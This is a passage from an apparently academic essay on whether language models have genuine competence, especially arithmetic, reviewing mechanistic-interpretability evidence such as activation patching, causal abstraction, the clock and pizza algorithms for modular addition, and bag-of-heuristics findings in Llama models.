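Researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for at first, but they shouldn't require a model's competence to resemble a person's. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the habit of treating any difference from the human way of solving a problem as proof that the model's solution isn't general. They imagine a language model that learns a general algorithm for addition different from the one people use. In their view, the model would be as competent as a person and might add better. If the definition of a competence included facts about brains, no computer could have it, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

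Few sceptics need to be chauvinists. They can object to a model's method of adding because it isn't general, whether or not it resembles a person's. Millière and Rathkopf agree that generality matters, and they reject a giant table of sums for the same reason. The charge of chauvinism therefore removes a bad argument but doesn't provide a good one for the opposite view, and a researcher who finds an unfamiliar mechanism still has to show how far it extends.

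In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to describe what mechanisms would count as understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they find three kinds in language models. A model has *conceptual understanding* when one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has *principled understanding* when a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorized facts. In arithmetic, the three might be treating "7", "seven" and "VII" as one number, knowing that 3 + 4 is 7, and having a general method for adding.

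Beckmann and Queloz take their example of a feature from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature activated most strongly only when the bridge was present in the input. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to mean that the feature helps cause the model's output and doesn't just correlate with the topic.

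The feature is certainly a cause at ten times the maximum, but that is far outside the range in which the network normally works, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question about bridges. Beckmann and Queloz also conclude that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude heuristics in the same model. Even if a model has a general circuit for some kind of problem, a heuristic may have produced the answer that an evaluator is looking at. They accept this, and recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task instead of asking whether language models understand. That is also a better way to judge the developer's claim, since finding an ordering circuit somewhere in GPT-5.4 wouldn't establish that the model used it for 2,048 names.

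### Whether heuristics exclude competence

If crude heuristics did produce the answer, does the model lack the competence? Yetman discusses BERT, a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) showed that it relied on several heuristics, including answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The nurse was followed by the pilot" and the second is "The nurse followed the pilot", but it worked well on the usual test sets.

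Yetman's account of representation requires an internal state that carries information about something, and a system that uses this information to behave robustly. Behavior is robust when it doesn't depend on small details of the situation. Yetman thinks a heuristic may still meet this condition if it fails in some situations, as Maha's right turns would in another city, because every ability fails under some conditions. A man can be good at making friends even though he can't befriend a jellyfish. BERT's heuristic may be robust enough if we want to explain why it did so well on the usual test sets, but its failures on other test sets matter a great deal if we want to know whether it understands language in general.

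This could make competence too easy to claim. Any heuristic is robust on the inputs where it works, so someone who chooses the range of inputs after seeing the results can credit a model with a competence for every heuristic it has. As with ideal conditions, the person making the claim has to state the range first. The claim "BERT can judge whether one English sentence follows from another" is then false. A claim restricted to sentences where shared words are a reliable guide might be true, but it would not be very interesting.

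With that restriction, Yetman's point is convincing, and it agrees with Harding and Sharadin's concession about the man whose heuristic works on every Ming vase. Relying on heuristics doesn't by itself rule out competence. A bag of heuristics that gets all 10,000 two-digit sums right, using parts that many sums share, has a competence for adding two-digit numbers, but not for adding numbers in general unless its rules also cover longer ones.

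### Four tests

The developer's claim requires a stable mechanism inside the network, meaning one that the network uses across many problems and wordings. The mechanism doesn't have to be a rule that anyone wrote or could state, or resemble a person's method. Four tests remain after these arguments, and a researcher could apply all of them to two-digit addition.

1. *Shared cause.* A component, or a group of them, should help to produce the answers to many problems of the same kind. Damaging the part that computes the carry should affect the 4,500 sums that need one and leave the other 5,500 alone. A network that memorized its answers separately fails this test.

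2. *Breadth of inputs.* The shared mechanism should work over the whole range that the claim covers, including problems unlike those in the training text.

3. *Causal use.* The network has to use the quantity that the proposed method refers to. A probe may be able to read the carry from the activations even though nothing later in the network depends on it. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for evidence that an internal state carries the information and also that changing the state changes the output to match. If a researcher changes the carry from 1 to 0 during 36 + 59, column addition predicts 85.

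4. *Errors separable from the mechanism.* To excuse a particular wrong answer, a researcher has to find its cause outside the mechanism, and to show that the mechanism gives the right answer once that cause is gone.

Millière and Buckner explain how a test of this last kind could work for grammar. Suppose a model gives a plural verb to a singular subject, and a probe finds that the activations encode the subject as plural. The researcher changes the activations to encode a singular subject and leaves everything else the same. If the verb becomes singular, the wrong internal value caused the error, and the part of the network that matches verbs to that value was working properly.

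Whether the mistake counts against the model depends on what competence was claimed for it. If the claim was that the model can match a verb to a number it has already worked out, the mistake came from outside that competence. If the claim was that it can make verbs agree with their subjects, the mistake falls within that competence, because agreement requires working out the subject's number. The developer faces the same choice over the 2,048 names. A network that connected Amy to Carl correctly and then answered "no" because of a general bias toward "no" made a performance error. A network that failed to track the connections because the list was too long may have reached a limit of the procedure itself.

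## Finding the mechanism: methods, and the clear case of small networks

People outside OpenAI can't look for an ordering procedure in GPT-5.4, because the company hasn't released the model's weights. In many other networks, researchers can read or change any number during a forward pass. This work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Many earlier studies, especially between 2016 and 2019, used probes to test what information a network's activations contained. Because the network may not use that information, researchers now also change the activations and see what happens to the output.

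### Finding the parts that matter

Suppose a model correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59 and 88 to 36 + 52. In *activation patching*, a researcher saves the model's activations on 36 + 52, then runs the model on 36 + 59 with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer changes to 88, that activation carried the difference between the two sums. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the difference travels, perhaps from the position of the second number to the equals sign.

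A successful patch is evidence of where the relevant information is, but it doesn't identify what the activation represents. The output would have been 88 whether the replacement contained the number 52 or the finished answer.

Patching usually picks out a small set of components, called a *circuit*, and the researcher then has to check whether the circuit is enough to do the task. This means ablating everything else, either by setting the other components to zero or by fixing them at their average values. *Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's behavior that remains. A common formula is

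faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a score such as accuracy, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model gets 96% of sums right, the circuit alone gets 86% and the fully ablated model gets 1%, the faithfulness is 85/95, or about 89%.

A high score means that the circuit is enough to do the sums in the test. It doesn't show how the circuit gets its answers, since a lookup table stored in a few components would also score well. Researchers often also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, to see whether the model needs the circuit.

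### Testing a proposed algorithm

The next step is to propose an algorithm with named variables, such as the last digit and the carry in column addition, and to test each variable with an *interchange intervention*. Take 36 + 59 = 95 and 21 + 42 = 63. The researcher runs the model on the first sum, but replaces the part of the activation thought to encode the last digit with its value from the second sum. If the model uses column addition, it should answer 93, with the 9 from the first sum and the 3 from the second. Since 93 isn't the right answer to either sum, the model is unlikely to give it unless it handles the last digit separately from the tens. A bag of heuristics with good rules for last digits could also pass this test, so the researcher has to test the carry separately.

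Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that researchers sometimes call interchange interventions "activation patching". The operation is the same, but in an interchange intervention an algorithm predicts the result, and that prediction can be wrong.

A variable can be spread over many neurons, like Smolensky's pattern for coffee, which makes it hard to guess what to patch. *Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and others published in 2023, uses examples to learn what to patch. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The variables were the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month.

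Let h₁ be an activation from the question that the model is answering, and h₂ the matching activation from another question. The method looks for a small number of perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix R, and replaces h₁ with

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The product Rᵀh₁ gives the coordinates of h₁ along those directions, so the formula swaps these coordinates for the other question's and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Training adjusts R, but not the model's own weights, to make the patched model's answers match the algorithm's predictions. For example, if the model is answering "two months after April" and receives the starting month from "six months after October", the algorithm predicts December, which is two months after October. The original answers to the two questions are June and April.

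*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could patch either the starting month or the number of months with more than 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while accuracy for the resulting month reached 100%. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the month with the number. It doesn't show how the MLP adds them, because any method that gets from October to December would produce the same results.

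### Networks and algorithms that change in step

Geiger and colleagues propose a condition for saying that a network runs an algorithm, called *causal abstraction*: intervening on the network must change it in the same way that the matching intervention changes the algorithm. This is stricter than an earlier proposal by philosophers, which required only that a physical system's states can be matched to the algorithm's so that both follow the same sequence. Critics objected that almost any system meets the earlier condition under some matching.

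Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the condition is

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated change in the algorithm and running the algorithm.

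Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal (B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂), and outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. The network that carries it out represents B₁ across two neurons, one computing max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when the two inputs are equal, and only one is 0 otherwise, so τ sets B₁ to 1 when the two neurons have the same value. Another two neurons do the same for B₂.

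On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the output is 0. Suppose we replace the values of the second pair of neurons with those from a run in which the last two inputs were both 1. In the algorithm, B₂ becomes 1 and the output becomes 1. The network's output also changes to 1, as it must if the network implements the algorithm.

The algorithm leaves out some of what happens in the network, such as which neuron in a pair was positive, and nothing in it corresponds to one of the later layers. An abstraction can ignore such details as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. For trained networks, the predictions are seldom all correct, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how often they are. More than one algorithm can also meet the condition. Geiger and colleagues show that the same system can be divided into different sets of variables, each with its own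 description. The tests can still rule out algorithms whose predictions fail.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest results come from small networks trained on a single task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Each number is a single token without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 37 comes after 36.

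Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as representing numbers as rotations and composing the rotations. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network first turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

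cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. Every other c gives a lower value. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies w, and the score for c is a weighted sum of the results.

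This is easy to check by hand on a clock face with 12 numbers, where 8 + 6 = 2 because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. At 30° per number, 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The table adds a second frequency, at 150° per number.

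| Candidate answer c | Score at 30° | Score at 150° | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 more than the highest-scoring wrong answers, and a little noise could reverse the order. With two, the margin is 1. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2.

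Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights that turn neurons into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, and the weighted sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. Nanda and colleagues also ablated parts of the computation and measured the *loss*, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The circuit is therefore sufficient for the task, the network depends on it, and the other frequencies slightly worsened performance on balance.

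### Competence before performance

The network didn't use this method from the start. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new sums until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. An epoch is one pass through the training data. This delayed generalization is called *grokking*. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the network learned to add around epoch 10,000.

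To find out when the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network in two ways. They kept only the five frequencies in the scores to see how well the general method worked alone. They also removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums to see how much the network still relied on memorized answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies |
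|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the general method improved and the network relied on it more for the training answers, but results on new sums hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers acted as noise, which held back the general method until the two were about equally strong. Training included *weight decay*, which pushes weights toward smaller values. The general method solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalized.

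Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic interference*. It is close to an ideal example of a hidden competence, although the competence developed gradually. The loss computed using only the five frequencies was still falling during cleanup, so the circuit was working before epoch 9,400 but wasn't finished.

Nanda and colleagues also had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to keep. At epoch 5,000, the claim that the network had a general method its behavior did not show would have been at least partly right, but hard to prove.

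### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found that other networks use a different one. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared two designs, one with ordinary attention and one in which attention gave every position the same fixed weight. The network with ordinary attention learned the clock. The one with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

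cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can work out the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. In this method, the score for an answer c at one frequency is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b.

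That factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint can't distinguish them, even though their sums, 8 and 10, are different. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a faint signal. Using several circles with different frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

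Networks of both kinds can answer every sum correctly, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Damaging the networks can reveal the difference, as with Evans's two speakers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy on one circle didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4% and the clock network got 100%. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variance in the damaged pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

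The clock has to multiply values computed from a by values computed from b, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different strengths of attention, they found that the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention got stronger, though some seemed to use both. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

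Many networks used neither in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clear circles, and among networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The analysis of the clock is convincing for the networks that use it, but it does not establish that every network that adds correctly has one, or that pretrained language models do.

Millière and Rathkopf also cite these networks as a possible case of interference, in which a cruder circuit could spoil the results of a more general one. The experiments better support the opposite reading, since the copies of the pizza method mostly corrected each other's errors.

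### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and other reported methods are versions of one algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 that meets both.

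In a network, a neuron with the right frequency can respond to one such list of possible answers. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no such exact lists, so the neuron responds to an approximate list of numbers that are close together on its circle. Each frequency leaves many possible answers, but usually only one answer fits all the frequencies.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough at modulus 113 for at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. At modulus 10,000, eight are enough. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks, including clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, closely followed a logarithmic curve.

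McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise points out that many circuits can implement one algorithm. Describing both as one algorithm is enough to explain why the two networks handle sums they never saw in training, but not to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because the factor that depends on a − b appears only in the pizza. Unifying descriptions also call for some caution. McCracken and colleagues recount that researchers had earlier extended the clock to networks that learn to combine permutations, but that a later group found a different mechanism in networks trained under the same conditions.

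The clock also has features of both an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. Like a heuristic, a single frequency responds to one pattern in the input and favors some answers but doesn't determine the answer by itself, and the five contributions add up in no set order. But the whole method is an algorithm, because it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers by the same steps. Trigonometry ensures that all the frequencies favor that answer, a guarantee that the three made-up heuristics for 36 + 59 lacked.

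### One circuit for numbers and variables

All these networks were trained on sums in a single form. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether a network would use the same circuit when it first had to look up some of the numbers. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. They left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network still got 99.4% of the left-out sums right.

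The second layer's MLP did the adding, and it received nearly the same activation whether the sum contained numbers or variables with those values. Exoo and colleagues then extracted the adding circuit and fed it all 3,481 pairs of numbers directly, and it got 99.94% of them right. One component therefore helped produce the answers to both kinds of problem, which meets Davies's requirement of a shared cause.

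The attention heads looked up the variables' values. In the first layer, they copied each variable's name to the number assigned to it, and the names in the sum to the equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attended to the numbers whose names matched.

The network learned to add numbers in its first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables jumped soon afterward, when the lookup mechanism formed, but until about step 14,500 it failed on sums in which b was the second term, because its attention didn't reach the value of b. The adding circuit was already working, so these errors are evidence against the network's ability to work out sums with variables, but not against its ability to add. A second training run showed the same pattern with a different variable, but Exoo and colleagues analyzed the mechanism mainly in one run.

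### A place for the carry

Modular addition of single tokens involves no carrying, but long multiplication does. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without any written working. If S is the sum of the digit products that belong in one column, and γ is the carry into that column, then

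digit = remainder of (S + γ) after division by 10

next carry = (S + γ)/10, rounded down

The carries went as high as 30. With spaces between digits, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products exactly right. Without spaces, the one network they trained got 1% and never learned the middle digits. They suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit, whereas without it the same activation has to represent one digit and predict another. They haven't yet tested this against other explanations, such as the extra positions letting the network do more computation.

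In the network with spaces, the activations at the space before a digit lay on a ring, and their angle tracked the carry. To test whether the network used this information, Satariyan and colleagues patched activations between problems with different carries and the same S, or the closest available. If S is 47 and the carry is 10, the total is 57 and the digit is 7. Patching in an activation from a problem with the same S and a carry of 5 should change the digit to 2. In one of the middle columns, 84% of the digits changed to the predicted value when the patch came after the fifth of the six layers.

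In another column, patches from matched problems, made at every layer, worked 85% to 95% of the time, while patches that used an average over unmatched problems worked about 10% of the time. However, because S is the same in both matched problems, the activation might represent the total S + γ instead of the carry alone. In some other columns the patch worked only partly, apparently because the carry was still at the neighboring space. The errors that remained after training were nearly always off by one, which could result from a slightly wrong carry or a slightly wrong angle for the digit itself.

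The format affected what each network learned in training, so the two have different weights, and there is no evidence that the one trained without spaces ever developed a mechanism for carrying. The missing spaces help explain why it lacks the competence to multiply, but they don't show that it had the competence and the format got in the way. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pretrained language models didn't learn arithmetic from a format that gave the carry its own place.

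## Arithmetic: the evidence for a bag of heuristics

The clock came from small networks trained only on sums. A pretrained language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, and may never form a method as tidy as the clock. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four such models without training them further on sums: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that all four do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

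Each problem combined two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents each of these numbers, and the answer, as a single token, so it must produce 158 in one forward pass.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first patched activations one component at a time, for example from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. Few attention heads in Llama3-8B made much difference. Three of them were used for all four operators, and each copied a different part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The MLPs did most of the remaining computation.

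This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 with everything else fixed at its mean activation. Faithfulness here is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, so it isn't the share of problems the circuit got right. The circuit could rank a wrong answer slightly above the right one and still have a faithfulness close to 1.

A probe could decode the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward in the 32-layer model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched the neurons in these later MLPs one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the output. For each operator, keeping only the top 200 neurons in each of the 16 layers (3,200 in total, or about 1.5%) preserved most of the circuit's faithfulness.

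### How 158 comes out ahead

They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many plots had an obvious pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which covers 4,216 different problems. The vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream can be converted into scores for the possible answers, and for some neurons the scores are higher for answers that fit the pattern. Other neurons are active depending on only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even. These neurons often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

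The table shows how such contributions could add up for 226 − 68. The range rule is from the neuron in layer 24. The other three are kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues found, simplified here so that each adds exactly one point.

| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
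| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No other number gets four points. The network can apply most of these rules without first computing the answer. Both 226 and 68 are even, so the result is even. The remainders when 226 and 68 are divided by 5 are 1 and 3, and 1 − 3 is −2, which is equivalent to a remainder of 3. A rough subtraction, 230 − 70, is enough to find the range. The tens digit is harder because it depends on whether the last column needs a borrow.

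Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort the neurons. They listed types of rule: a number or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or has certain digits, or the two numbers are equal. They added another type for division, where a neuron may favor a few unrelated results. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems that the neuron responded to most strongly and accepted the match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. For rules that favor answers directly, it also considered how much the neuron favored the right answer. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one rule.

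Some of these rules are always correct where they apply, but most of those leave many answers possible. One subtraction neuron is active when the two numbers are equal and favors 0. A multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13 and favors answers such as 585 and 936, which are also multiples of 13.

### Removing the heuristics

If the neurons matched to a rule contribute to the answers, switching them off should mainly lower accuracy on the problems the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for each rule on 100 problems it covered and 100 it didn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule, and because the remaining rules still favor the right answer, as they should in a bag of heuristics.

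In a second experiment, they chose the rules that fitted a given problem and its correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that didn't fit. This shows that the labels can be used to find neurons that matter for a given problem. It is weaker evidence about the network's method as a whole, because many of the chosen neurons favor features of the correct answer. If a network had worked out 158 by some other method and used these neurons only to turn the result into a token, removing them would reduce accuracy in a similar way.

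The important neurons also differed between operators. Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of each operator's neurons are unique to it, but their own measurements suggest a lower figure. The number of neurons that two operators shared, divided by the number important to either, averaged 54%. For two sets of 3,200, that means about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, are in both. The share unique to one operator is then probably 30% or less. Neurons that respond to one of the numbers in the question could be useful for several operators, whereas separate tables of memorized sums and products would be unlikely to overlap so much.

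### How the heuristics develop in training

The modular addition network in the previous section memorized its training sums before it developed a general method. To look for a similar change in a language model, Nikankin and colleagues used copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In the earlier copies, the heuristic neurons that remained in the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. Removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an older method that could do the sums without them.

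Pythia is a poor model for this purpose, though. Even at the end of training, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, since half the answers were 0. Step 23,000 was the earliest copy with what Nikankin and colleagues considered good arithmetic, so an earlier method could have appeared and disappeared before then. Pythia's history also doesn't show whether a model that is good at arithmetic develops another method later.

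### Neither an algorithm nor memorization

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use something between a robust algorithm and memorized answers. The case against memorized answers is strong because the important neurons respond to patterns shared by large groups of the 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300. If the competence in question is adding numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B nearly has it, and the heuristics would be the mechanism behind it.

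The case against an algorithm is weaker, partly because people chose the categories. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to impose human abstractions on a model. Their list allowed 83 remainders, any of which could apply to either number or to the result, as well as many ranges and digit patterns. With so many rules available and a threshold of 60%, a match shows that a rule describes much of a neuron's behavior, but it doesn't establish exactly what the neuron computes. Neurons that matched no rule also affected the answers.

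The list had no category for a carry, which depends on the last digits of both numbers. A neuron that responded to carries would have been left unclassified or put in another category. Satariyan and colleagues describe the study as finding no part of the network dedicated to carrying, but its categories weren't designed to find one. A label such as "remainder 2 when divided by 5" also doesn't exclude a more general method, since a neuron in a clock mechanism could get the same label. Other researchers have proposed that these models represent numbers with Fourier features or on a helix, and Nikankin and colleagues think the Fourier account describes part of a larger mechanism.

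Another limitation is that they searched for the circuit using only problems the model got right. This is a sensible way to find what produces right answers, but other components may be involved when the model gets a problem wrong. They compared the neurons on right and wrong answers in a separate analysis, but that analysis is more relevant to the cause of the errors than to the method.

They also point out that all four models encode several digits as one token, while the methods people use require separate digits, so a model with single-digit tokens might work differently. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, cite work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that encode 347 as a single token.

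### Carrying across several digits

A model that writes an answer one digit at a time has to write the leftmost digit first, even when that digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column, as in 147 + 255 = 402. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column to the right of the digit they are writing. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the columns further right, and in this account the model guesses. The middle digits of 147 + 255 are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, so the model would choose at random between 3 and 4 as the first digit.

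To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums for each of several carrying patterns. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, while Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token. The table gives each model's accuracy on the first digit for four of the patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Predicted by one-column lookahead | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
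| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the middle column | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Middle digits add up to 9, carry from the last column | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Middle digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

The two models that write single digits make their mistakes where the proposal predicts, which is good evidence that they don't reliably work out the whole carry before they start writing. But they do much better than a coin flip, so they must be getting useful information from elsewhere, perhaps the last column. Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the activations just before the first digit, and these correctly predicted the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. That doesn't rule out a carry signal, because a network could detect that the last column adds up to at least 10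 without computing its digit.

For random sums, they predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, a closer match to what Mistral and Gemma achieved. They treat the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But if the digits are random, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the prediction should be about 95%. Gemma exceeded this with 97.1%, or 98.0% when it was shown one worked example.

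Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict because it can be larger than 1. With four numbers, it can be as high as 3. The three models got between 93% and 99% of sums right with two numbers, but only 38% to 60% with four. Limited lookahead can't be the whole explanation, because the last digit of a sum never depends on a carry, yet with four numbers Mistral got that digit right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%.

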